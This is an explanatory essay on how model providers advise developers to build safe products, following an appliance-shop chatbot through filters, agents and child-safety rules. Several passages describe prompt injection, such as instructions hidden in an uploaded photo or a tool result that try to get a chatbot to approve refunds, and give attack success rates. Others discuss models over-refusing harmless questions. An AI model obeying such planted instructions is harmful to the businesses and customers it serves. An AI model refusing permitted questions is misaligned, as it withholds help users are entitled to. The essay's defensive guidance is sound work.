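# Responsible-use guidance for developers who build on language models, and how it relates to formal safety frameworks

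## What is responsible-use guidance, and who writes it?

Responsible-use guidance is advice on how to build a safe product on top of a language model. The companies that make the models write most of it, though public bodies and non-profit groups write some too. Typical recommendations are to decide what the product may discuss, filter the model's inputs and outputs, test before launch, and give people a way to report problems. The guidance itself sets no penalty for ignoring it, which distinguishes it from the contracts, licences and laws that apply to the same product, and from the frameworks in which model makers set out how they will handle severe risks from their own models.

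### The provider, the developer and the end user

The *provider* trains the model and offers it to others. The *developer* builds a product on it, and the *end user* uses that product. For example, a small firm that sells kitchen appliances online might want a chatbot to answer questions about orders, refunds and faulty toasters. It cannot afford to train a model, so it builds on another company's. The firm is then a developer, even if it employs only one programmer, and its customers are the end users. This is an ordinary case. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), written for people building on the company's Llama models, lists customer support first among the uses its readers probably have in mind.

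Terms vary between documents. EU law often uses "deployer" or "downstream provider" for a firm like this one, while several US laws use "frontier developer" for the company that trained the model, so "developer" and "provider" can each mean either the company that trained the model or the one building on it. Terms can also vary within one company's writing. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes in a footnote that the "user" of its service may be a developer or an end user, depending on context.

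The firm can get its model in two main ways. It can use an API (application programming interface), through which its software sends each customer's message to the provider's computers and receives the model's reply. Because the provider runs the model, it can inspect the traffic, block a request or close the account. The firm can instead download an open-weight model, a file of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training has set), and run it on whatever machines it likes. The provider can then no longer monitor its use. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded Llama model unless someone sends Meta the text or publishes it.

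Many small firms will fall between the two, renting an open-weight model from a cloud company. Meta lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among many hosts, and warns that hosts may add their own terms. The host's share of the work depends on what the customer buys. Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for everything from the model to the safety systems in a finished product such as its Copilot assistant. When customers build on a model, Microsoft keeps the platform running and secure but shares responsibility with them for design, tuning and integration. The appliance firm is in this second position, so it cannot assume that its host has dealt with the toaster questions.

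### Safeguards in the model and around it

A *model-level safeguard* is a protection trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A *system-level safeguard* sits around the model, such as a filter, a login requirement, or an employee who reads certain replies before they go out. This distinction follows from one Meta drew in the first edition of its guide, between a general-purpose model and a product with a defined use. Training can make a model unlikely to write racial abuse for anybody, but it cannot teach the model that a particular firm gives no refunds after thirty days, or that the firm's chatbot should never talk a customer through opening a microwave oven. The April edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) therefore places the most context-specific protections at the system level. Another reason for this placement is that some measures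 applied early in a model's development can damage both its performance and its safety.

Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, which advises customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, divides the same product into four layers: the model, the platform's safety system, the application and the "positioning". The application layer includes the developer's standing instructions to the model and the design of the user interface. Positioning means telling people what the product can and cannot do. The developer does the application and positioning work itself. At the model and platform layers, its job is mainly to choose well and then check that the chosen protections do what it needs.

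How much of this the firm must supply depends on whether it uses an API or open weights. With an API, the provider can run its own system-level checks on every message. A downloaded model has only the safeguards built in during training, so the firm has to find, install and run any others. Meta offers free tools for this, but cautions on its *Llama Protections* page that no single guardrail fits every case and recommends combining its tools with others.

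### Four documents on the firm's desk

The firm will come across four kinds of document that all seem to be about safety. They differ in who writes them, who they are for and, above all, what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Harms it covers | What follows if it is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-use guidance | Providers, cloud companies, public bodies, non-profit groups | Mostly developers | Everyday failures and misuse of a product: false or offensive answers, privacy leaks, abuse by customers | No penalty of its own |
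| Usage policy | The provider, sometimes with added terms from a cloud host | Developers and, through them, end users | Prohibited uses, such as fraud, disinformation or running a power grid | Errors, restricted access or a blocked account; with open weights, breach of the licence |
| Safety framework | The provider | The provider itself | Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks | The provider breaks its own published commitment; the developer has nothing to breach |
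| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Providers, developers or both, depending on the statute | Whatever the statute names, from privacy to catastrophic incidents | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

Meta's wording distinguishes guidance, which it recommends, from usage policy, which is binding. It tells developers that the Llama models are available "subject to" a licence and an acceptable use policy, and that developers "should also take advantage of" the practices in its guide. Developers don't have to sign a usage policy to be bound by it. Anyone who uses Llama 3 agrees to Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy*, and anyone who downloads Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight models agrees to the company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

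Ignoring guidance carries no penalty of its own, but it can make other penalties worse. OpenAI recommends that developers send a *safety identifier* with each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user, though its *Safety best practices* states that these codes "are not required". OpenAI also scores requests for risk. According to its *Safety checks*, an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. The identifiers help OpenAI to block the one customer responsible instead of the whole organisation. If the appliance firm doesn't send them, it breaks no rule, but it could lose its chatbot because of a single abusive customer.

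The safety framework governs what the provider does with its own models. The firm is less likely to need it than the other documents, but it is the easiest to mistake for advice. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, records how the company tested its Muse Spark model under its framework and why it judged the remaining catastrophic risk acceptable for release. Such a judgement does not cover whether a chatbot will invent a refund policy. Writers of guidance mostly send their readers elsewhere for legal advice. Microsoft says that its page is not legal advice and that its recommendations may be insufficient for some situations, and Meta tells developers to weigh its recommendations against the rules of the places where they will sell.

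### From OpenAI's API to Meta's guide

Guidance of this kind grew out of the first commercial APIs. OpenAI opened its own in June 2020, at first to a small group, and controlled its use largely by reviewing what each customer meant to build and limiting how much text an account could generate. In March 2022 the company published what it had learned, concluding that there is "no silver bullet". It had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not prepared for. Its early rules had focused on risks such as political disinformation, but real cases included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy, which is a fair argument for the now standard advice to write the policy first.

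This is a company's account of its own service, and it gives no rates, so readers can't tell how common any kind of misuse was. It does include one finding specific enough to be useful. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's replies because it expected propagandists to want long articles. When it ran a pilot of long-form writing, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and it began to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. Yet in its current advice to developers, OpenAI still recommends limiting output length to reduce the chance of misuse, and it cites no evidence for this. A limit may well make sense for a support chatbot, which doesn't need to write essays, but OpenAI's published experience gives little reason to rely on one.

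Three months later, in June 2022, OpenAI and two other firms that sold access to language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued a joint statement, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It rests on three principles:

- **Prohibit misuse.** Providers should publish usage guidelines, forbid high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics, and enforce the rules, for instance with rate limits, filters or approval of each application before launch.
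- **Mitigate unintentional harm.** They should evaluate their models, reduce bias in the training data, and document known weaknesses, because some harm will get past any amount of prevention.
- **Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders.** They should build diverse teams, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat the workers who label data and review outputs with respect.

The statement addresses providers, so the appliance firm would have found few instructions in it. It matters to developers because, under the second principle, the three companies ask that a model's documentation include safety practices for particular uses. A provider that does this is writing a guide for developers. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive quotations, but the statement sets no deadline and includes no way to check compliance. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on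 such models, praised it as a first step and called for more voices from academia and civil society, arguing that the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

The three companies had based their principles on their experience with APIs and only hoped that they would carry over to open models. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use with open weights and published its *Responsible Use Guide* alongside it. Releasing the weights meant giving up the power to monitor developers or cut them off, so Meta had to rely on the licence and on persuasion. In the guide's opening letter, Meta explains that the licence prohibits certain uses, but that developers also play a critical part in making sure products are safe. The think tank New America, in its *Responsible Use*, read the guide as Meta's response to one of the central fears about open models. Meta also uses the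 guide to make developers responsible for assessing the risks of whatever they build.

Meta revised the guide three times in 2024, each time for a new generation of models. The April edition, for Llama 3, reorganised the advice around the model level and the system level. It also moved the instruction to write a content policy from the chapter on fine-tuning (further training of a model on one's own data) to the opening stage, where firms that never fine-tune would still see it. The July edition, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) for Llama 3.1, added sections on code, languages other than English, and models that call outside tools such as a web search. The September edition, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) for Llama 3.2, added guidance on reasoning about images. By Llama 4, the document had become Meta's *Developer Use Guide*, with new material on agents, systems that carry out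 tasks in several steps. The audience stayed the same, and the guide's web page kept "Responsible Use Guide" in its title.

### The other authors, and which guides are still alive

Three other bodies turn up often in the providers' own documents or alongside them:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a general AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, adapt it to generative AI; organisations of any kind may use it, and none has to.
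- The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, first addressed model providers in 2023, then widened Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) to companies that adapt or host models and to those that build applications.
- The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, describes Meta's tools and their place in Meta's guide in AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta*.

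Some of this guidance is out of date. OpenAI maintains its page, and by September 2026 the sample code there used GPT-6 Astra, a model from that year. Microsoft has only partly updated its guidance. It has renamed its content filters "Guardrails" throughout, but still illustrates the choice between models with GPT-3 and GPT-4. NIST's framework is still in use, at least at Microsoft, which organises its 2026 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, an account of its own practice, around the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). The AI Alliance still describes Llama Guard 2, a filter that Meta has since replaced more than once.

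The Partnership on AI has moved from writing guidance to tracking what providers disclose. The newest item on its own list, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, dates from November 2024, but in May 2026 the Partnership reported on thirteen providers, including Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. Smith (2026) writes in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that more is now known than ever about how people use these models, but that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. Without that information, it is hard to learn whether the guidance works, because the obvious test would be to compare harm rates with and without it.

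Meta is the hardest to place. In September 2026 it still listed the Developer Use Guide in the safety menu of its developer site, next to its newer Muse models. But the companion page, *Developer use guide resources*, recommends Llama Guard 3, although Meta had issued a newer version with Llama 4. For Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model released in August 2026, Meta put its advice in the model card, the description that accompanies the download. The card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, urges developers to add guardrails, run their own safety tests and have a person confirm any action that cannot be undone. It also mentions a usage policy, but has only "[link]" in place of the web address. Meta does not count Muse Glimmer as "Frontier AI" under its safety framework because the model is less capable than Muse Spark, though it assessed the severe risks as a precaution. If the appliance firm picked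 Muse Glimmer for its chatbot, the download would come with a few paragraphs of safety advice, whereas the guide for Llama 2 ran to more than twenty pages.

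## What do the guides tell developers to do, and what purposes do they serve?

The providers give developers much the same advice, but Meta's guide is the easiest to follow because it covers a product's development from first idea to launch in four stages. In the September 2024 edition, Meta calls them determining the use case, model-level alignment, system-level alignment, and building transparency and reporting mechanisms. The appliance firm could work through these stages in order and use the other companies' guides to fill any gaps.

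### What the chatbot may talk about

In the first stage, the developer decides what the product is for and identifies whom it could harm, perhaps by interviewing likely users or studying similar products. It then writes a content policy, which sets out what the product may and may not produce, taking into account the users' ages and the laws of each sector and region. The later stages depend on this policy, because annotators use it to label training data and filters enforce it. Firms that don't have a policy can start from published examples. On its companion page, Meta points to thirteen harm categories from MLCommons, an industry body that builds AI benchmarks, including violent crime, defamation and "specialized advice". Google supplies sample rules in full sentences, one of which bars an application from generating instructions for phishing scams and other illegal or deceptive activities.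 Neither list covers a chatbot that promises a refund the shop doesn't give, so the firm would have to write that rule itself.

Meta thinks that avoiding a trade-off between safety and helpfulness when enforcing a policy is "probably impossible". Any check on content will sometimes miss material that violates the policy and block material that doesn't. Meta's example is a policy against helping with scams. If a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates, the model can refuse, which Meta calls arguably the most aligned and least helpful option, or explain in full, which is arguably the most helpful and least aligned. As the model gets stricter about scams, it also becomes more likely to refuse a user who asks how to protect themselves from identity theft.

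The question about identity theft is plainly acceptable, so refusing it is a detection error, and a better model or filter would make fewer such errors while still catching swindlers. The Ponzi question is hard because the policy is vague. An explanation might help a swindler, but it also teaches people to recognise the scheme. Better detection can't settle whether "assistance with scams" includes such an explanation, so somebody at the firm has to decide and write the answer down. Meta leaves the balance to each developer's discretion, though it has since pushed its own models towards answering. Meta reports putting great emphasis on reducing refusals of harmless requests in its description of Llama 4 Scout, which appears on Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

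### Training the model, or leaving it alone

Model-level alignment takes up more of the guide than any other stage, although a firm that rents a finished model can skip most of it. Meta divides the work into preparing data, training and evaluation. The data should represent the people who will use the product, so a shop with German customers needs German examples. Meta advises against removing everything offensive from the data, because a model trained without abusive text may fail to recognise abuse later. New America gave the example of a chatbot for prospective college students. If its makers removed all violent language from the underlying model, the chatbot could not interpret a later instruction to reject violent questions.

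For the training itself, Meta describes four techniques:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on examples that people have labelled for helpfulness and safety.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback.** Annotators rank several answers to the same question from best to worst under the policy. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.
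- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback.** The language model itself predicts which of two answers better follows written guidelines, and the developer adds these predictions to the human rankings.
- **Context distillation.** The developer puts an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a hostile prompt, collects the answers and trains the model on them, so that it learns to answer that way without the instruction.

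All but the last depend heavily on the people who label the data or write the guidelines. Meta warns that annotators' opinions can make a model more one-sided on subjective questions. On the companion page, it suggests having two or three people review each item.

Evaluation combines automatic benchmarks, human raters, language models acting as raters, and *red teaming*, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Meta recommends that red teams come from varied backgrounds and include experts who can judge whether an answer is really dangerous. It also recommends testing the model with privacy attacks. For instance, if the appliance firm had fine-tuned its model on old customer emails, a tester should check whether the chatbot will repeat them, or whether an outsider could work out that a given customer's messages were in the training data.

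### Filters, standing instructions and complaints

In the third stage the developer adds protections around the model, chiefly input and output filters. Meta describes a list of banned phrases as the simplest output filter and a trained classifier as more effective but more difficult, partly because a word that is suggestive in one conversation may be medical in another. It recommends that filters cover every language spoken where the product is sold. It also suggests deciding in advance what happens to users who repeatedly break the rules, and retesting the whole product after any change to the model's instructions, since fixing one problem can create another.

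Those instructions need more thought than developers may expect. Meta's description of Llama 4 includes a template that developers can adapt. The template includes instructions that the model need not be respectful when a user asks for something rude, and that it should not refuse prompts about political and social issues. This may suit a general companion, but a shop that used the template unchanged would have a support assistant that would insult its products or discuss elections if a customer asked.

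Meta also states that Llama 4 is not designed "to be deployed in isolation". Meta ran its safety tests for common uses on the model together with Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's filters, so those tests do not cover a developer's system that runs the model without a filter.

The last stage concerns the people using the product. Meta tells developers to explain the system's limits before or during use, to disclose any outside tools that supply its answers, and never to claim or imply that an AI agent is human. Users should have a way to complain. A thumbs-down button is enough, though a free-text box is more likely to turn up problems nobody expected. Staff should then watch the rate of complaints and read the complaints along with a selection of ordinary outputs. Reading ordinary outputs matters because a customer who receives a wrong but generous answer about refunds has no reason to complain,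 so the firm would find the mistake only by reading conversations that nobody had reported.

### Images, tools, languages and code

Meta adds separate advice for four capabilities, each of which opens a new way for things to go wrong.

A model that reads images can also read instructions written in them. A customer might send the appliance firm a photograph of a broken kettle beside a note with instructions for the chatbot to approve a refund, and a filter that checks only typed text would miss the note. Meta recommends a filter built for images and makes developers responsible for blocking illegal uploads. It also says developers should restrict images and questions that would reveal a person's identity, health or demographic details, unless they have obtained the right to disclose that information.

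When a model calls an outside tool, such as the firm's order database, the tool can return text that hijacks the model, or the model can send the tool a malicious query. Meta advises developers to check the returned text before the user sees it, scan for attempts at manipulation, and choose reputable suppliers.

Language is a less obvious risk, because a model may write fluently in a language in which nobody has tested its safety. The Llama 4 page lists twelve supported languages, although Meta trained the model on text in 200. Polish is not one of the twelve, but if the chatbot answered Polish customers in good Polish, the firm might well assume that the model's safeguards worked in Polish too. Meta suggests either testing the model thoroughly in such a language or adding a filter that blocks it. Google's customers face a similar problem, because Google Cloud says that most of the benchmarks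 for its models, and all of its fairness evaluations, are in English.

For products that write code, Meta recommends code-specific benchmarks, training data free of known security flaws, and a filter that catches insecure code before it reaches a live system. It advises developers to check for both malware written on request and accidental vulnerabilities.

### What the other companies add

OpenAI's guide is a list with no stages, and much of it overlaps with Meta's. It tells developers to use a moderation tool (OpenAI's is free), attack their own product before others do, take reports from users, and be honest about limitations. Its most distinctive advice is to give users and the model less freedom. For example, a drop-down menu can replace a text box, and the software can answer a support question by showing the best existing help article instead of writing a new answer. Showing existing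 articles may be the best idea in any of the guides for the appliance firm, because it prevents the chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both recommend similar limits, and New America also considered a tightly defined use one of the best protections available. None of them cites a measurement, but the advice is plausible because a product that does less has fewer ways to fail. The drawback is that tight limits can stop the product from answering questions that a fixed menu wouldn't cover, which is presumably why the firm paid for a language model.

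OpenAI also borrows "know your customer" from banking. Users should generally have to register and log in, and asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. OpenAI concedes that linking to an existing account won't suit every product, and a shop that asked for identity papers before answering simple product questions would soon lose customers. OpenAI also wants a person to review outputs before anyone relies on them "wherever possible", especially for code and in high-stakes fields. Reviewers should be able to see the original material, such as the notes behind a summary. Employees can't approve every reply from a live chatbot before it is sent, so the firm would have to choose which replies to hold back, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to choose them.

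Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* arranges its advice in tiers from basic to comprehensive. At the basic level, developers keep an identifier for each request so that they can trace a bad one, consider requiring an account, explain the permitted uses, and warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. The intermediate level includes limiting users to set prompts or a fixed body of documents, and switching on free filters that Anthropic has built. The comprehensive level adds a team of people who examine prompts that Claude or a moderation tool has flagged. The tiers show a small firm what to do first, which OpenAI's list does not. The two companies also recommend human review for different purposes. In OpenAI's guidance, a reviewer checks an answer before anyone uses it, to protect the user from the model, while in Anthropic's, reviewers look for abusive users and remove them.

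Google recommends four steps: understand the application's risks, consider adjustments to reduce them, test, and then gather feedback and monitor use. Its guide is the most helpful of the five on how much testing a product needs. A haiku generator can do less damage than software that drafts contracts for law firms, but more kinds of people will use it, so it may receive more hostile or strange inputs. Google distinguishes malicious inputs, such as a request for a hateful rant, from innocent ones that still produce harm, such as a request to describe a person of a particular ethnicity that gets a racist reply. It suggests that developers may want to judge a product by its worst results on the test set instead of its average, and that they can use a second language model to attack the product during testing.

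Google Cloud gives two warnings that are more specific than anything in the general guides. The company does not apply its safety classifiers to text that exceeds the model's length limit, so a developer who relies on them has good reason to limit the length of user input. If an application displays the model's output as a web page, an attacker may cause the model to include an image whose address contains private data. The user's browser then sends out that data when it tries to load the image. Google Cloud recommends cleaning the output and blocking images from outside sites.

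Microsoft tells customers who use the OpenAI models it hosts to identify harms, measure them, mitigate them and plan for operation. Its newer overview, which covers agents, has three stages called discover, protect and govern. Both sets of steps follow the company's internal Responsible AI Standard, which binds its own engineers.

| Guide | How the advice is organised | Filtering | What people do | How a developer knows it has done enough |
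|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Four stages, from use case to user reports | Inputs and outputs, in every language of the market | Label data, attack the model, read complaints and sample outputs | It is satisfied with the results |
| OpenAI | A list without stages | OpenAI's free moderation tool or the developer's own | Review outputs before use where possible; answer reports | No figure |
| Anthropic | Tiers, from basic to comprehensive | Free filters from Anthropic, at the intermediate tier | Examine flagged prompts and restrict abusive users | No figure |
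| Google | Four steps, with adjustment and testing repeated | Built-in filters with adjustable settings; blocklists and classifiers | Attack the application, rate test results, monitor feedback | It meets minimum levels that it set before testing |
| Microsoft | Discover, protect, govern | Filters on the model's output and controls on the agent's actions | Watch for security alerts and odd behaviour after launch | No figure |

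### Agents

When a chatbot writes something wrong, an employee can correct it, but if the appliance firm lets the same model issue refunds, a mistake costs money at once. The newer guides therefore cover agents in more detail, along with *prompt injection*, in which text the model reads while working contains instructions that override the developer's. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* calls this attack common and dangerous, and urges care with the connections through which an agent calls tools.

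Training a model to resist prompt injection reduces the danger but does not remove it. Meta trained Muse Glimmer, its open-weight model for agents, in this way, yet attacks in a benchmark of tool-using agents still succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25.6 per cent for a Google model of similar size, Gemma4-31B, and 40.3 per cent for the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B. These rates are for deliberate attacks, not ordinary conversations. The remaining risk is why Meta recommends having a person confirm any action that can't be undone. The appliance firm would need to decide which actions those are. Refunding a bank card and sending an email surely count. Neither Meta nor anyone else suggests an amount below which the agent may act alone.

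OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests that developers first set up tests, then use the most capable models until the agent meets its accuracy target, and only then try smaller models to save money. This sensible order prevents a firm from choosing the cheap model first and adjusting its standards to fit, although the firm still sets the target itself.

Microsoft (2026), which publishes a lot of guidance itself, acknowledged at its Build conference that "written policies do not translate into working runtime controls". It said developers scatter their controls across prompts, code and other software, and struggle to evaluate an agent as its circumstances change. Microsoft was introducing two open-source projects to fix this, so it had a motive for stressing the problem, but the diagnosis is plausible. For example, a policy that says "Do not refund more than the purchase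 price" is not enforced until somebody writes the code that checks the amount before the payment goes out.

### Products that minors use

Guidance is strictest where users may be children. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires organisations that serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate. It suggests that they explain the AI in terms young people understand, filter sensitive content, monitor conversations and have a way to escalate risky ones, and check ages where appropriate. Developers may not process the personal data of children under 13 until they have turned off OpenAI's storage of their data.

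Anthropic has a similar list and adds two disclosures. Organisations must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and should state on a website or in a similar public document that they comply with child-protection and privacy rules. Anthropic may also supply a standing instruction that makes Claude behave more carefully with children, but warns that such measures "are not infallible".

Both companies back this advice with possible audits. OpenAI reserves the right to inspect, and may suspend customers for repeated or serious noncompliance. Anthropic promises periodic audits, but it acts only when an organisation has a high violation rate and has not adopted the safeguards. It then asks the organisation to adopt them, and may close the account if the organisation refuses or the violations continue. Anthropic would apparently take no action against an organisation that ignored the list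 but had few detected violations. Nobody is in a position to audit the use of open weights. Meta states that Muse Glimmer is not meant for people under 18, and that anyone who deploys it where minors might use it must assess and reduce the risks.

The hardest part for a developer may be saying exactly what is unsuitable for a fifteen-year-old. In OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the company acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. It therefore published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that sorts content according to a written policy. They cover six topics:

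- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media group that advised on the policies, said that developers had often been starting from scratch and that the release would help set a "safety floor". Five of the six topics concern what a message contains or promotes, but none deals directly with a teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot. everyone.ai, the other outside adviser, has written a first policy of its own on overreliance and exclusivity. OpenAI also notes that the release does not reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

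Guidance on child sexual abuse material applies to every product, including those for adults. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* divides the work into preventing, detecting and reporting. For detection, it recommends *perceptual hashing*, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse material and can find a match even if someone has resized or altered the file. OpenAI adds that its moderation tool is no substitute, because the category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. A shop that lets customers upload photographs of faulty goods would therefore need a separate tool. Anthropic lists several suppliers in its *Child safety guidance for developers* but requires none of them, on the grounds that no single design suits every platform.

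### No pass mark

None of the five companies gives a number that a product has to reach. Meta tells developers to keep improving a fine-tuned model until they are satisfied with it. Google comes closest to a standard by advising developers to set minimum acceptable levels before they test, which stops a firm from deciding that its results are good enough after seeing them. Anthropic wants developers to restrict users with "high violation rates" but does not define "high". OpenAI says its child-safety recommendations are not "a universal standard of care".

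Suppose the appliance firm tries 200 awkward questions on its chatbot and gets no bad answers. By a standard rule of thumb, if the true failure rate were above 1.5 per cent (three divided by the number of tests), a clean result would turn up less than one time in twenty. At a rate just under 1.5 per cent, a chatbot that gets 1,000 similar questions a day would still give almost 15 bad answers daily. The guides don't specify what failure rate is acceptable, how many test questions are enough, what share of conversations staff should read, how quickly someone should answer a complaint, or what should make the firm switch the chatbot off.

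When a guide sets no numerical threshold, two firms can both claim to follow it even if one tests for an afternoon and the other for a year. There are still reasonable arguments for leaving the numbers out. A failure rate that nobody would notice in a haiku generator could be disastrous in software for drafting contracts, and a single figure might encourage firms to stop as soon as they reached it. AI Alliance's *Safety for Your AI Systems* warns that "impressive-looking numbers" easily create a false sense of security, and that benchmarks go stale, partly because their questions end up in the training data of later models. These concerns justify varying thresholds by field or changing them over time, but not omitting them.

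The general guides also don't require developers to prove that they comply. Developers don't have to file a report, keep a record for inspection or hire an outside tester. The main exception is the under-18 guidance, under which OpenAI may warn or suspend customers who "fail to demonstrate compliance", but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

### Why the companies publish them

The guides' stated purpose is to teach developers. Meta describes a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat", with default safety settings that developers can change to suit their product. The companies also agree that several imperfect layers of protection work better than one, and that the right settings depend on context. The AI Alliance, which recommends Meta's guide and which Meta lists as a partner, gives examples of how context matters. Invented details are welcome in a tool that suggests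 ideas for artworks but harmful in one that supplies facts. Google's Gemini once generated ethnically diverse pictures of America's Founding Fathers because its makers had overcorrected for bias in the training data, although the same diversity would have been desirable in a picture of a modern office.

The providers argue that developers must do much of the safety work, because only developers know how people will use the product. Anthropic considers developers "best positioned" to handle the risks of their own deployments because they control the design, the users and the content. OpenAI also calls developers "best positioned". Google writes that "the onus is on developers" to apply its models responsibly.

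The argument is sound but incomplete. A provider can't know a shop's refund terms or whether its customers are mostly pensioners or teenagers, but it knows more than the developer about how it trained the model and where the model failed in testing. If it runs an API, it can also see how people abuse the model across many customers. New America made the main criticism in 2023, when it said that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust" in developers and that even those with the best intentions might struggle. It called Meta's guide frustratingly unspecific and asked for worked examples and more technical detail. It did not think the responsibility itself was unfair, calling it "a lot to ask, but it is not too much". OpenAI's remark about experienced teams supports the criticism, and its ready-made teen policies are the sort of help New America wanted. It would be fair for developers to decide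 what is acceptable and for providers to supply measured results for their models and filters. The general guides give developers plenty of instructions but contain almost no such measurements.

Meta's *Responsible AI* states that the company adopts the practices it expects of others when it releases its own generative AI. If so, asking developers to do this work looks less hypocritical. But a company with Meta's staff can follow these practices far more thoroughly than a business with one programmer.

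A sceptic could suspect three other motives, and the evidence is strongest for promotion. Meta encourages developers to combine all of its safety tools with other guardrails. OpenAI puts its own moderation tool first and advises those who serve minors to use its latest flagship models. Google recommends Google Search to correct factual errors, and Microsoft directs readers to its own security alerts. Many of these tools are free, and a free filter is probably an improvement for a firm that has none. The child-safety pages are less self-promotional, and OpenAI recommends tools from Google, Meta and Microsoft there. But the general guides seldom name a rival product and include no error rates, so developers can't use them to compare filters.

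Meta also had reason to defend the open release of its models. The first edition of the guide, published in July 2023, opens with an account of what open science has achieved. Later that year Meta cited the guide in a policy document for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, describing the launch of Llama 2 as evidence of its "thoughtful and careful approach". Others used the guide in the same debate. A week after a White House executive order on AI, New America examined it in an article that urged lawmakers not to limit the potential of open models. By August 2026 Meta was defending open release in other ways. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta released the model on the same day as a long essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the risks of AI and the regulation of open models.

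The evidence that the guides were meant to forestall regulation is weaker. Showing governments a voluntary guide could help a company argue that it needs no new rules, but a careful company that expected rules and wanted to influence them would do the same. The guides contain no argument against legislation. Meta notes that some markets may increasingly require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and on its companion page it refers newcomers to the European Union's AI Act for help in thinking about values and risk.

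## How do input and output filters work, and how should a developer set them?

Suppose a customer writes to the appliance firm's chatbot: "Your toaster caught fire and burned my hand. I could kill whoever packed it. Order 4471, I want my money back." This is an ordinary complaint that a good shop would answer quickly. But it mentions fire, injury and killing, and asks for a refund, so a badly set filter could easily block it.

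### One message through the chatbot

An *input filter* checks the user's message before the model's answer is passed on. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes two ways to run one. In blocking mode, the model waits for the check to finish. In parallel mode, both start together, which saves time, but the model may have done some work before the filter rejects the message. OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the model is too costly or risky, which seems clearly true of a chatbot that can issue refunds. A filter can also keep a product to its purpose. OpenAI's sample filter, for example, blocks customers' requests that a support agent do their maths homework.

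If the complaint passes, the model queries the firm's database for order 4471. A *tool check* can examine the query before it runs, such as by confirming that the order belongs to this customer. It can also examine the returned record for planted instructions. OpenAI's guardrails library checks for prompt injection at both points. By default, it blocks the offending call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the customer, but a developer can set it to halt the whole run.

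The model then proposes a refund, which should wait for human approval like any action that can't be undone. OpenAI's software can save its progress, so an employee can approve the refund hours later without making the customer start again.

Finally, an *output filter* checks the reply. It needs the customer's message too, because "Yes, that's perfectly safe" could be about toast or about a plug that is sparking. The shop's software can then send the reply, replace it with a fixed message, hold it for an employee, or send it and log the result. The software also needs a rule for when the filter doesn't return a result. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse an action if its review times out. If the shop's filter fails, the shop could reasonably still send an ordinary reply, but it shouldn't send a refund.

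In products with several agents, these checks may not cover every agent. In OpenAI's software, the input filter runs only for the first agent in a chain, and the output filter runs only for the agent that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle, such as one that issues refunds, would have neither, so OpenAI advises developers to put a check next to any tool that changes something.

The shop has good reason to be more lenient about what customers say than about what the chatbot says. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for Meta's newest Llama Guard filter, explains that input filtering stops unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe message safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more but also led to more refusals. An input filter triggered by the word "kill" would block an injured customer's message,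 even though the model would probably have replied politely. Attempts to hijack the chatbot are an exception to this leniency, since the damage may be done before there is any reply to check.

### From word lists to written policies

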